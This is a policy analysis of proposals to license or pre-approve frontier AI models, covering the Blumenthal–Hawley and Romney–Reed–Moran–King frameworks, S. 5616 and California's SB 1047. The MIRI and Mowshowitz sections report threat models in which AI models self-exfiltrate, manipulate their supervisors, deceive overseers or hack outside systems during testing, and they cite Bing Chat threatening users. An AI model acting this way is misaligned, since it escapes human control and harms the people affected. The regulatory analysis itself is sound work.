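The fourth reason, deep uncertainty, seems the most damaging to the comparison. Economists call uncertainty Knightian when people cannot put reliable probabilities on the outcomes. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate in similar patients is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A tester could send a model 3,000 requests, find no harmful answer and calculate the same bound. But the bound would hold only for requests like those in the test, and attackers choose requests that testers did not think of. Even for ordinary requests, a rate of 0.1% would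 mean a million harmful answers per billion requests. Hadfield similarly argues that drug developers can use established science to decide which risks to test for and how to analyse the results, whereas red-team tests of AI are still largely improvised.

Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval altogether. They recommended that governments experiment with policy, learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve testing methods, which could make approval more workable later. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed a similar sequence.

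### Objections to the design of a licence

Guha and colleagues ask whether anyone could write a fair standard for a technology with no fixed purpose. Car safety tests work because they imitate real crashes, but a foundation model may be used as a tutor, a programmer or a legal assistant. Its developer may not know which when the regulator decides whether to approve it.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a frontier regulator would only have to decide whether a model creates a severe risk to public safety, not whether it gives good legal advice. Anderljung and colleagues chose this scope, and Salvador narrows the task further by matching requirements to the planned form of deployment. The standard can then depend on the danger rather than the use. This answers much of the objection, but it covers only the dangers that somebody has thought to list.

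Regulators must also decide when an updated model counts as a new one that needs its own approval. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024, including 221 in 2023, compared with 64 in 2018. According to Guha and colleagues, the agency has begun to let companies specify some future updates in advance so that the original approval covers them, but this does not extend to use in a new setting or group of patients. Salvador proposes letting a deployed frontier model stay in service during routine safety retraining if the developer notifies the regulator and repeats a sample of tests. Both methods suit small corrections better than updates that add a major new ability.

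Guha and colleagues also doubt that licensing AI models would do much to prevent biological attacks. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and of DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. Guha and colleagues found broadly similar information on Wikipedia, and suggest that controls on laboratories and suppliers might work better. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted DNA companies to screen orders, but in addition to regulating models. The Wikipedia comparison is a good argument against licensing the chatbots of 2023, but a regulator would have to repeat the comparison for each more capable generation.

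The objection that government lacks the capacity to run a licensing system is harder to answer. Officials would need enough expertise to set criteria, examine applications, detect violations and withdraw licences. According to *Check Before Launch*, a 2026 memo from the think tank Third Way, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $15 million, which is too little to assess models reliably and systematically. That is a small fraction of what one leading model can cost. A high compute threshold limits the number of reviews but does not make each one easier.

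Licensing could also reduce competition. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, warns that it could burden less-resourced organisations, impede safety research and concentrate the market in a few rich companies. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the risk to competition and suggested subsidies for smaller applicants. They also noted that anyone who can afford to train above a high compute threshold can probably afford to comply. A high threshold helps small developers, but not a new company trying to reach the frontier.

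### Designs of 2025 and 2026

Except for Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-level rules, the newer academic designs keep much of the earlier thinking about approval. They differ mainly in when the developer argues its case and who or what enforces the decision.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes introducing requirements gradually. Companies would at first only notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators already do. The case would cover expected abilities, information security and testing plans. Eventually regulators might have to approve particular runs, as they do certain high-risk biological experiments. Officials would gain experience before they had to refuse anything, which fits Carpenter and Ezell's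 advice. However, the proposal ties each step only to rising capabilities and risks and doesn't define a specific trigger.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would require more at the outset. Developers would have to make the safety case for releasing a model before they began to develop it, when its abilities are hard to predict. The paper also addresses a legal question that the 2023 designs mostly passed over. It argues that even if the First Amendment protects language models as speech, the procedures built into an approval system would adequately protect developers. That may be optimistic, since US courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before someone speaks.

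Other designs try to make evasion harder. Salvador's scheme begins with a computing figure that the developer reports, and a dishonest developer could understate it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices attached to the chips that could block a very large training run without a cryptographic licence. The licence could expire after a set time, so the authority could end it by declining to renew. The authority could also sign its approval for one specific run. The same devices could therefore enforce either a developer licence or a training permit, but only on chips fitted with them.

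*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) extends tiering to users. Existing compute thresholds and company safety policies set requirements for developers as models become more capable, but do little to specify who may have access to those abilities. The proposal would use the same thresholds and tests to assign tiers of access, so that releasing a model would not automatically give every customer all its abilities.

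Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the idea of "regulatory markets", which would change who decides more than the other academic designs would. The government would set an outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing non-AI tools do, and then license several competing private regulators. Each AI company would choose a regulator, which would turn the outcome into detailed requirements and test the company's models against them.

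Private regulators could bring in expertise that a government agency cannot afford, but companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient one. The government would therefore have to check that each regulator was achieving the required outcome. This is feasible for frequent, measurable problems such as bias in hiring software, but much harder for rare catastrophes, because several years without a biological attack would reveal very little about the quality of a regulator's tests.

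## The 2023 proposals in Congress to license AI developers

The idea of licensing AI developers reached the Senate in May 2023, two months before the first academic designs for a licensing system appeared. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May and asked for an agency with the power to license his company's most advanced work. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, led the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. By September, Blumenthal and Hawley had turned the idea into a one-page framework for a law.

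### Altman's licensing agency

Altman set out the plan when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, as Justin Hendrix records in *Transcript* (2023), published by the news site Tech Policy Press. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before deployment, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

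It is unclear from this whether a licensed company would need new permission for each model. "Any effort" could mean a company or a single project, while a test before deployment amounts to a release licence. Hawley also asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Altman replied that audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause, and this time described standards a model should meet before training.

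Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems the law should cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of computing, which would have to move up or down as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and improvised two examples: changing a person's behaviour or beliefs, and helping to create new biological agents. The first would be difficult to use because GPT-4 could probably already persuade some people of some things, and Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he did not want licences for what existing models could do. He wanted them for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, and hoped to keep start-ups, researchers and open-source developers outside the scheme.

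Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license a reactor before anyone can build it. He was mainly interested in the threat of losing the licence, which would give a company a strong reason to be careful. Altman agreed that the proposed AI agency should be able to revoke licences. But a nuclear licence covers one plant, so the closest AI equivalent would be permission for one model.

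Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted something more like drug approval. A company would have to convince outside scientists that a model's benefits outweighed its harms, which is also one of the P3CO criteria. Marcus had in mind products that reach about 100 million people, and suggested that releasing them to one million or ten million first might reveal problems early enough to fix them. This approach makes more sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as those from bad medical advice, than for help with a biological weapon, where a single user could cause the harm.

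Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Microsoft's licences for models and data centres

Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, endorsed Altman's call. Its *Governing AI*, a blueprint for AI law, proposed one licence for developing or deploying "highly capable" models and another for running the data centres these models depend on.

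Microsoft proposed starting with a compute threshold and replacing it fairly soon with one based on capabilities. To obtain a model licence, a developer might have to notify the regulator before large training runs and look for dangerous or unexpected abilities. Internal and external experts would test the model extensively before release. The remaining risk would determine how the developer could deploy it, and monitoring would continue afterward.

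Data-centre operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and perhaps export controls. Microsoft also borrowed the "know your customer" rule, under which banks check their clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. An operator would check who was using a model in sensitive cases, and might report computing use that looked like a large training run. Developers would have to use licensed data centres, but could build their own to the same standards.

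This would give the regulator a second source of information. If an operator reported a large run that no developer had declared, officials would know to ask about it. The check would be weaker when the operator and the developer are the same company or close partners. OpenAI, for example, developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer in Iowa that Microsoft had built exclusively for OpenAI's use.

At the launch, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that with licensing "the agency is informed of the testing" before a company deploys a model, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*. On its own, that describes a requirement to notify the agency. In September Smith described a requirement for approval, telling senators that a company could not make a model available "until you pass through that gate", according to the official hearing record (the Senate Judiciary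 Committee's *Oversight of A.I.*, 2025).

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley held a second hearing in July and announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act on 8 September. The one-page text from Blumenthal's office has five headings, the first of which covers licensing.

An independent oversight body would run the licensing scheme. It could audit companies that applied for licences, and would cooperate with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general with their own enforcement powers. It would also report on technical developments and on AI's economic effects, such as job losses. Its staff would face strong conflict-of-interest rules to limit industry influence and the movement of staff between regulators and companies.

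Companies would have to register with this body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", like GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The second category extends the scheme well beyond frontier AI. A small firm that sold face-matching software to shops might need a licence even if it had trained its model on a few chips.

To hold a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for:

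- risk management;
- testing before deployment;
- data governance;
- reporting adverse incidents.

The oversight body would also keep a public database where consumers and researchers could look up models, significant incidents and failures that had caused harm. The senators did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

The framework's second heading was liability. The oversight body could take action against a company whose model invaded people's privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other harm that the law recognises, and the people affected could sue. Congress would clarify that AI falls outside Section 230, the provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The senators did not say whether a licence would count in a company's favour in court, though a company that had passed an audit would presumably argue that it should.

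The other headings covered export controls, disclosure to users and researchers, and protection for consumers and children.

### What the senators left undefined

The framework sets no threshold for "sophisticated", which could mean as capable as GPT-4 or trained with as much computing power. President Biden's executive order, which included a compute threshold, came seven weeks later. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the government would have to define key elements of the technology before it could license the firms developing it.

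There is no test for refusing a licence either. The conditions require a company to have certain programmes but do not specify what should follow from the results. A developer that tested a new model carefully and found that it could help a novice make a biological weapon would have met the testing condition. Whether it could still release the model would depend on what counts as adequate risk management, which someone would still have to define.

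The senators also set no time limit for a decision. If a company could go ahead once the oversight body missed a deadline, the licence would work much like a power to block. If the company had to wait for a decision, an understaffed body could delay a harmless model for months without refusing it.

The biggest uncertainty is whether a licence would cover a company or a model. The framework's text refers to "companies seeking licenses", and Blumenthal told the September hearing that the scheme was for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, which sounds like a developer licence. Smith praised the framework at the same hearing but described an approval step for each model or application. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, also backed "issuing licenses for advanced general-purpose AI models". Some of the framework's supporters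 may therefore have been endorsing different laws.

The company with three models might need only one licence under Blumenthal's description, but it would need permission for each release under Smith's. Neither description clearly requires permission for each training run, although Smith's written testimony (*Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, 2023) suggested that licence holders might have to give notice of large ones. The testimony also listed the effect on open-source models among the details Congress still had to consider.

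### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, opposed a new agency at the May hearing. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Montgomery argued that existing regulators could act on present harms without waiting for a new one. Senator Chris Coons answered that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. Under questioning, she also accepted that some AI tools might need a licence.

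Blumenthal returned to this objection in September, when he addressed colleagues who thought existing laws were sufficient. He said the country already had laws on airline and drug safety, but nobody concluded that it could do without specific rules for cars or medical devices. The analogy supports having rules for AI, but not necessarily a licence, because many products have to meet safety standards without advance approval.

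Hirono doubted that licensing could cope with the range of things AI can do. She pointed out that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without a licensing scheme. She was also dissatisfied with IBM's approach, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Altman responded that licences should be reserved for much more powerful future systems. By contrast, the framework also covered GPT-4 and facial recognition.

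In May, Hawley, who would later co-sponsor the framework, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus, who had also warned of regulatory capture, replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that current law has gaps, for example over mass-produced misinformation. Hawley thought the threat of being sued was powerful in itself. The September text included both a licence requirement and a right to sue, along with conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff.

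Blumenthal warned in May that Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. The framework he published four months later does not cover the oversight body's budget, staff numbers or pay.

At the September hearing, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, argued that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint to AI development", because AI software crosses borders instantly and other countries would build their own systems with or without American parts. Altman had told the same subcommittee in May that the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive chips gave the US considerable influence over international standards. Nvidia sells those chips, so it had a commercial reason to play down the possibility of control, but Dally was right that a US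 licence would not bind a foreign developer. The framework proposed to address this with export controls on advanced models and hardware going to China, Russia and other adversaries. Dally dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction, and Blumenthal replied that science fiction "has a way of coming true". Dally did accept that high-risk uses might need stricter licensing.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought much of what Congress was considering was too weak. He called audits, assessments and certifications necessary "half measures" that companies turn into box-ticking, and said that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a system should exist. He wanted outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing, and rules on how companies design AI systems. Blumenthal then asked whether the licensing scheme and oversight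 body would be enough. Smith replied that a licence was indispensable for the riskiest systems but could not deal with everything, and that agencies such as the FDA would need their own AI expertise. Blumenthal agreed, and saw the new body working alongside them. Hartzog's criticism applies to the framework, since a company could maintain all four required programmes without ever deciding against a release.

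### From framework to bill

Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2023), but the year ended without a licensing bill. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), which reproduces a September 2024 copy of the text, lists the framework as proposed but not enacted. Altman's position had changed by May 2025, when he told senators that regulation should "not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported. Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill on advanced AI in September 2025, but it centered on compulsory federal evaluation of models above 10^26 operations, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

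## The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework and the bill that followed

The Senate's next licensing proposal was narrower than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and clearer about when a company would need permission. Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King attached it to a letter dated 16 April 2024 to the four senators who led the chamber's work on AI. The proposal covered only the danger that advanced AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. In December, the same senators and Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced a bill based on the proposal, but with a power to block releases instead of a licence.

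### Which models the framework covered

The four senators conceded that a dedicated person, particularly an expert, could already find much of the dangerous information online. They worried that a single tool would gather it and give it to non-experts who typed simple prompts. This concern partly answers the objection that chatbots reveal little that is not on Wikipedia, but it was more a prediction about future models than a finding about those of 2024.

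A model had to meet both parts of a definition to count as a frontier model:

1. Its training used more than 10^26 operations, the figure from President Biden's executive order.
2. It was either broadly capable and general-purpose, or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

The senators wanted regular reviews of the compute threshold. They did not adopt the order's much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order's reporting duty would therefore have covered a specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations, but the framework would not, even though biological weapons came first on the senators' list. The second half of the definition mentions such models but would cover only extremely large ones.

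Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, worried instead that companies could abuse the second part's exception for large models with a narrow purpose. In *AI #60* (2024), he wrote that he would simply assume that any model trained with that much computing power was general-purpose.

### From buying chips to releasing a model

The framework's first requirements covered hardware. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power for AI would have to report large purchases or heavy use to an oversight body and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. Like Microsoft's proposed licence for data centres, these rules could expose undeclared training runs.

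The developer would have to notify the oversight body before starting a training run but would not need its consent. It would also have to build in safeguards against the four risks and meet cybersecurity standards to protect the model from leaks and theft. The oversight body might also require reports on these safeguards and on cybersecurity.

A developer would need an evaluation and a licence to release a model. Each licence would cover a particular model's release, whereas Blumenthal and Hawley had left open whether licences would apply to developers or to models. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, described the requirement in its newsletter as mandatory licensing of developers. The evaluation would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks, so officials could not refuse a licence because a model might spread election misinformation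 or put people out of work.

The licence had tiers that allowed wider release for less risky models. A developer might be allowed to publish the weights of a low-risk model, but to offer a riskier one only to vetted customers or for limited public use. The company with three models described earlier would have to notify officials before all three training runs but apply for only two licences, since it never releases the research model. If officials thought the open model too risky to publish, the company could still ask to sell access to it, which should make it easier for officials to refuse publication.

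The senators offered four candidates for the oversight body:

- a new interagency body, perhaps modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States;
- the Department of Commerce, using its standards institute and its Bureau of Industry and Security;
- the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with supercomputers and classified information;
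- an entirely new agency.

The senators wanted the oversight body, whatever its form, to combine AI scientists and engineers with weapons and security specialists, whom other agencies could lend. Mowshowitz thought Commerce and Energy were the obvious choices among existing departments and was sceptical of the interagency option.

Narayanan, Ji and colleagues compared the framework with four other AI governance proposals in *AI Governance at the Frontier* (2025). They found it much shorter and less specific than the others, with no consequences for developers or computing providers that broke the rules. The framework also set no deadline for deciding on a licence.

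Some of these gaps are unsurprising in a discussion document. Romney called the framework a "starting point for discussion", and the senators invited comments until 17 May, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Congress never enacted it. The AGORA database lists it as enacted on 16 April 2024, but that is the date of the letter. The following month, the senators who received the letter helped to produce a road map for AI legislation. Roll Call reported in *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) that the road map and its supporting material mentioned existential risks only once.

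### MIRI's criticism

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, replied on the last day for comments. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) welcomed the proposal but argued that it dealt with misuse and neglected loss of control. The senators had in mind terrorists or hostile states using a model. MIRI was also concerned about harm that no user intends, which could occur if a model launched a cyberattack to obtain more resources, copied its own weights to a less secure place, or manipulated the people supervising it. As an example of unintended behaviour, MIRI cited Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had threatened users in 2023, though it acknowledged that the harm was minor.

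This difference affects when a review should happen. Customers cannot misuse a model before they have access to it, so a check at release makes sense for that risk (theft is the main exception). A model that acts on its own can do damage during training or internal testing. MIRI therefore recommended tests for dangerous autonomy from the training stage onward. It also wanted security standards designed to prevent a model from escaping as well as being stolen. The same measures would probably serve both purposes at first, but MIRI thought the more specialised measures would take so long to build that the standards should come well before tests could detect the danger.

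Mowshowitz wondered whether the senators' four risks might be enough after all. He argued that any model capable of taking control of the future could certainly help with a cyberattack if connected to the internet, and that reliably preventing such help would require a degree of control over the model that should carry over to other dangers.

The argument works better for detecting a dangerous model than for controlling one. A test of hacking ability would probably flag the kind of model that MIRI feared. But screening requests and vetting customers, which can reduce misuse, do not restrain a model that breaks out of a test on its own. In the incidents disclosed in 2026, models under test entered outside companies' systems. That risk was on the senators' list, but the incidents happened during testing, which a release licence does not cover. They therefore support MIRI's point about timing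 more than its point about the list of risks. Mowshowitz also expected that checking models only at release would eventually be insufficient.

MIRI admitted that its main recommendation would be difficult to carry out. To test for misuse, experts can choose the most dangerous tasks and see whether a non-expert completes them with the model's help. Testing for autonomy requires establishing everything the model can do, and nobody knew how to tell whether testers had drawn out all of its abilities. MIRI proposed doing more research before models became more capable. That is reasonable research policy, but a licensing authority would have had to decide in the meantime how to handle inconclusive results.

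Three of MIRI's other comments bear directly on how a licence would work.

Developers often make a model safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this quickly and cheaply with further training. MIRI said that a model with published weights should therefore count as having no such protection. Under a tiered licence, officials would have to ignore the refusals when deciding whether a model was safe enough to publish.

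MIRI thought companies should not be "grading their own homework" and wanted the oversight body or another suitable organisation to audit both the models' safety and the developers' security.

MIRI cited research suggesting that the computing needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, by December 2026 about 6 × 10^24 operations would achieve what took 10^26, the framework's threshold, when the senators wrote in April 2024. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly, and eventually to replace it with one based on capabilities.

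### What changed in S. 5616

The five senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The office would coordinate with eight named agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, and each would lend it at least one employee for a year or more. This combined the Commerce option with part of the interagency option. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with national-security experience would run the office.

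Unlike the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, the bill covered staffing. It allowed the office to hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules on appointment and pay, which might have helped it compete with AI companies for experts. The bill also authorised $50 million, more than three times the 2026 budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But an authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money later, and the bill did not specify how many years the sum was for.

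The bill kept the two-part definition and added that the model must be "accessible to users in the United States". This would cover a foreign model offered to Americans. But a model awaiting release is not yet accessible to users, unless the developer's own staff count. The sponsors cannot have meant to exempt every unreleased model from a pre-release review, so a court would probably include models that a company planned to offer. It is much less clear whether the definition covers a research model that a company does not plan to release.

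Under the bill, the government would have learned less about training than under the framework. The bill dropped the notice before a training run. Owners of data centres capable of 10^20 operations per second would have reported only their names and their facilities' locations. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud providers would have checked the identity of foreign customers and reported dealings that might threaten national security, but they would not have had to report large domestic purchases. Developers would still have had to follow the office's standards for red-team testing during development and cybersecurity standards from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They would also have had to report that they were following these standards, which might have indirectly revealed a new model.

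Most of the bill concerned release:

1. The office designs an evaluation that measures how far a model increases the risk of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats.
2. The developer runs this evaluation on its own model, then sends the office the results and written notice that it wants to deploy.
3. The office may open a review. If it does, it grades the results against a standard rubric and can demand further material.
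4. It must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice and inform the developer within another five.
5. If it finds that the model poses insufficiently mitigated risks to national security, it may prohibit deployment. It must then explain the decision to the developer.

The evaluation compares the model with a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to any covered frontier model. The baseline therefore includes search engines and weaker AI models, but not a rival's frontier model that is already on sale. A developer could fail for offering help that customers can already get elsewhere. Excluding rival models seems unfair to the later developer, but including them would be worse because one dangerous release would lower the standard for every later model.

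The sponsors called the evaluation a "take-home test", according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office. MIRI had objected to exactly this arrangement. The reviewing office could request any additional material it considered necessary, possibly including access to the model, but the bill did not expressly provide for government testing. The reviewing office would not have to assess the developer's results unless it chose to open a review.

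The bill did not adopt MIRI's main recommendation either. It barred the office from requiring the evaluation to cover anything beyond the five listed risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, described it as a safeguard against misalignment as well as misuse (MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*). That description is accurate only where misaligned behaviour produces one of the listed risks. For example, a model's readiness to hack other computers unprompted might count as a cyber risk, but its willingness to deceive its supervisors probably would not.

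The Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes in the compute threshold to Congress at least every two years, based on what models could do. Congress would have to amend the law for the changes to take effect. If MIRI's figure is right, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to an eighth in the two years that could pass between recommendations.

### From a licence to a power to block

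The framework required a developer to get the oversight body's agreement before releasing a frontier model, while S. 5616 allowed the release unless the office prohibited it.

The bill required a developer to run the evaluation and give notice, and made it illegal to deploy a model after the office had prohibited it. It did not explicitly require the developer to wait during a review, so a company could apparently release a model the day after submitting its results.

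The sponsors probably expected companies to wait. The bill refers to "pre-deployment review", and Hassan's office promised officials a 90-day window in its summary. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to provide this window. The bill let the Secretary of Commerce issue regulations on timelines, and these could have required notice 90 days before release. Without such a regulation, the window limited how long officials could take but did not make the company wait.

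The summary also mentioned a "presumption of approval". The phrase is not in the bill, but it fairly describes the effect, since a model could go on sale if the office did nothing. The sponsors compared the process with the review of foreign investments, where most deals also need no permission. The comparison fits open models less well, because the government can order a foreign buyer to sell a company, but nobody can recall published weights.

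The bill also dropped the framework's tiers. The office could prohibit deployment or let it proceed, but had no express power to approve a model for vetted customers only. Because "deploy" included giving anyone outside the company access, a prohibition would also have stopped a small trial with trusted users. Officials who wanted a limited release would have had to prohibit deployment, suggest restrictions in their feedback and wait for the developer to apply again.

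The bill also did not provide for reopening a case. A review could begin only after a developer gave notice or requested a second review. If researchers discovered six months after release that a model could design a pathogen, the office would have had no clear power to review it again unless a new version required a new notice.

### One model from notice to second review

If the bill had become law on 1 January 2025, the office would have had to open by 30 June and issue its evaluation, standards and regulations by 1 January 2026. In this example, a developer gives notice of a new model on 19 January 2026, and the office uses all the time available. The last column assumes the Secretary has not imposed a waiting period.

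| Date in 2026 | Step | Could the developer release the model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 January | The developer sends its results and notice | Yes |
| 2 February | The office accepts the notice, which starts the 90 days | Yes |
| 2 May | Last day to finish the review | Yes |
| 7 May | Last day to inform the developer, and the office prohibits deployment | No |
| 1 June | The developer adds safeguards and requests a rereview | No |
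| 29 August | Last day to finish the rereview | No |
| 3 September | Last day to inform the developer of the result | Yes, if the office is now satisfied |

The whole process takes about seven and a half months. A developer that voluntarily waited would lose much of a model's commercial life. One that released the model on the day it gave notice could sell it for 108 days before the prohibition. The office could then presumably order the developer to switch off a paid service, but the prohibition would come too late if the developer had already published the weights.

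The 90 days began only when the office accepted the notice, and the bill set no deadline for accepting it. With a mandatory waiting period, officials could have delayed a release by asking for a more complete notice. Without one, a delay in accepting the notice would mainly have hurt the office, because the model could already be on sale.

The office's power to prohibit a model depended on informing the developer within five days of finishing the review, so the office might have lost that power if it gave notice late. The bill did not specify what would happen if the review took longer than 90 days.

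A developer that disagreed with a prohibition could request a rereview, which the office had to treat as a priority and conduct within 90 days. It could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days to confirm or change the decision. The bill did not require the developer to try one before the other. It created no special appeal to a court, although companies can usually challenge federal agency decisions under general administrative law.

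### Penalties

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Breaking any other requirement, such as the duty to give notice, carried a fine of up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the law.

The prison term gave companies a strong reason to obey a prohibition but a weaker one to submit to review. The office could prohibit a model only after reviewing it, and the first review had to follow a notice. A company that released a model without notifying anyone would therefore have risked fines and a court order, but apparently not prison. Ninety days of the maximum fine come to $90 million, less than a third of the $300 million cost of the model in the earlier example. A court order to withdraw the model would probably have worried such a company more than the fines.

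The Center for AI Policy, which had also backed the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, thought the bill struck the right balance. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), it argued that the bill would provide a great deal of security at "little or no cost to innovation" because it combined a presumption of approval and a fixed deadline with severe penalties. If companies did not have to wait, the burden on them would have been low, but the bill would also have provided little security for open models.

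### How the bill ended

Romney told Roll Call in June 2024 that the proposal was unlikely to pass that year, "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year. When the bill appeared in December, even the Center for AI Policy said it had come too late for that Congress and called it a blueprint for 2025.

The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), an entry in a science-policy bill tracker, lists no action after the bill's introduction. The Senate held its last meeting of the session on 3 January 2025, 15 days after the bill was introduced, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025). A bill that has not passed by the end of a Congress lapses and has to be reintroduced, according to TechCongress, a fellowship programme for technologists. Romney, who had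 not run for re-election, left the Senate on 3 January.

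## California's SB 1047 and the duty to write a safety protocol before training

While the licensing proposals in Congress stalled, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses had approved it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. No version required a developer to get the state's permission. The bill relied on self-certification, under which a company would write its own safety protocol before training and judge its own model before using it. The first version forbade companies to start certain training runs, but an amendment removed that rule four months later.

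### The safety determination of February 2024

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the planned model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A model had a hazardous capability if it would make certain catastrophes, such as a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon, much easier to cause. When making this determination, the developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later changes to the model.

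Developers of models behind the frontier had an easier route. They could make the determination if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had one, or than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. A company trying to build the world's most capable model could not use this route.

A developer that made the determination had to send a certificate explaining its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. It was then exempt from most of the bill's other requirements. A developer that could not make the determination had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and give the division a copy. It could not train the model if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or the model itself, could use hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. After training,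 it could test the model and try again to make the determination.

Under SB 1047, the developer decided whether the rule against dangerous training runs applied, so the rule was not a training permit, though it resembled one. The division could review annual certificates, publish summaries and advise the Attorney General about possible violations, but it could not approve or refuse a run. The Attorney General could sue, but a court could issue an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, which would be hard to show before training began.

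### The duties in the final version

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by retraining a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would update the two operation thresholds every year, but it could not change the dollar amounts, which would rise with inflation.

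The bill dealt only with "critical harms", which meant:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
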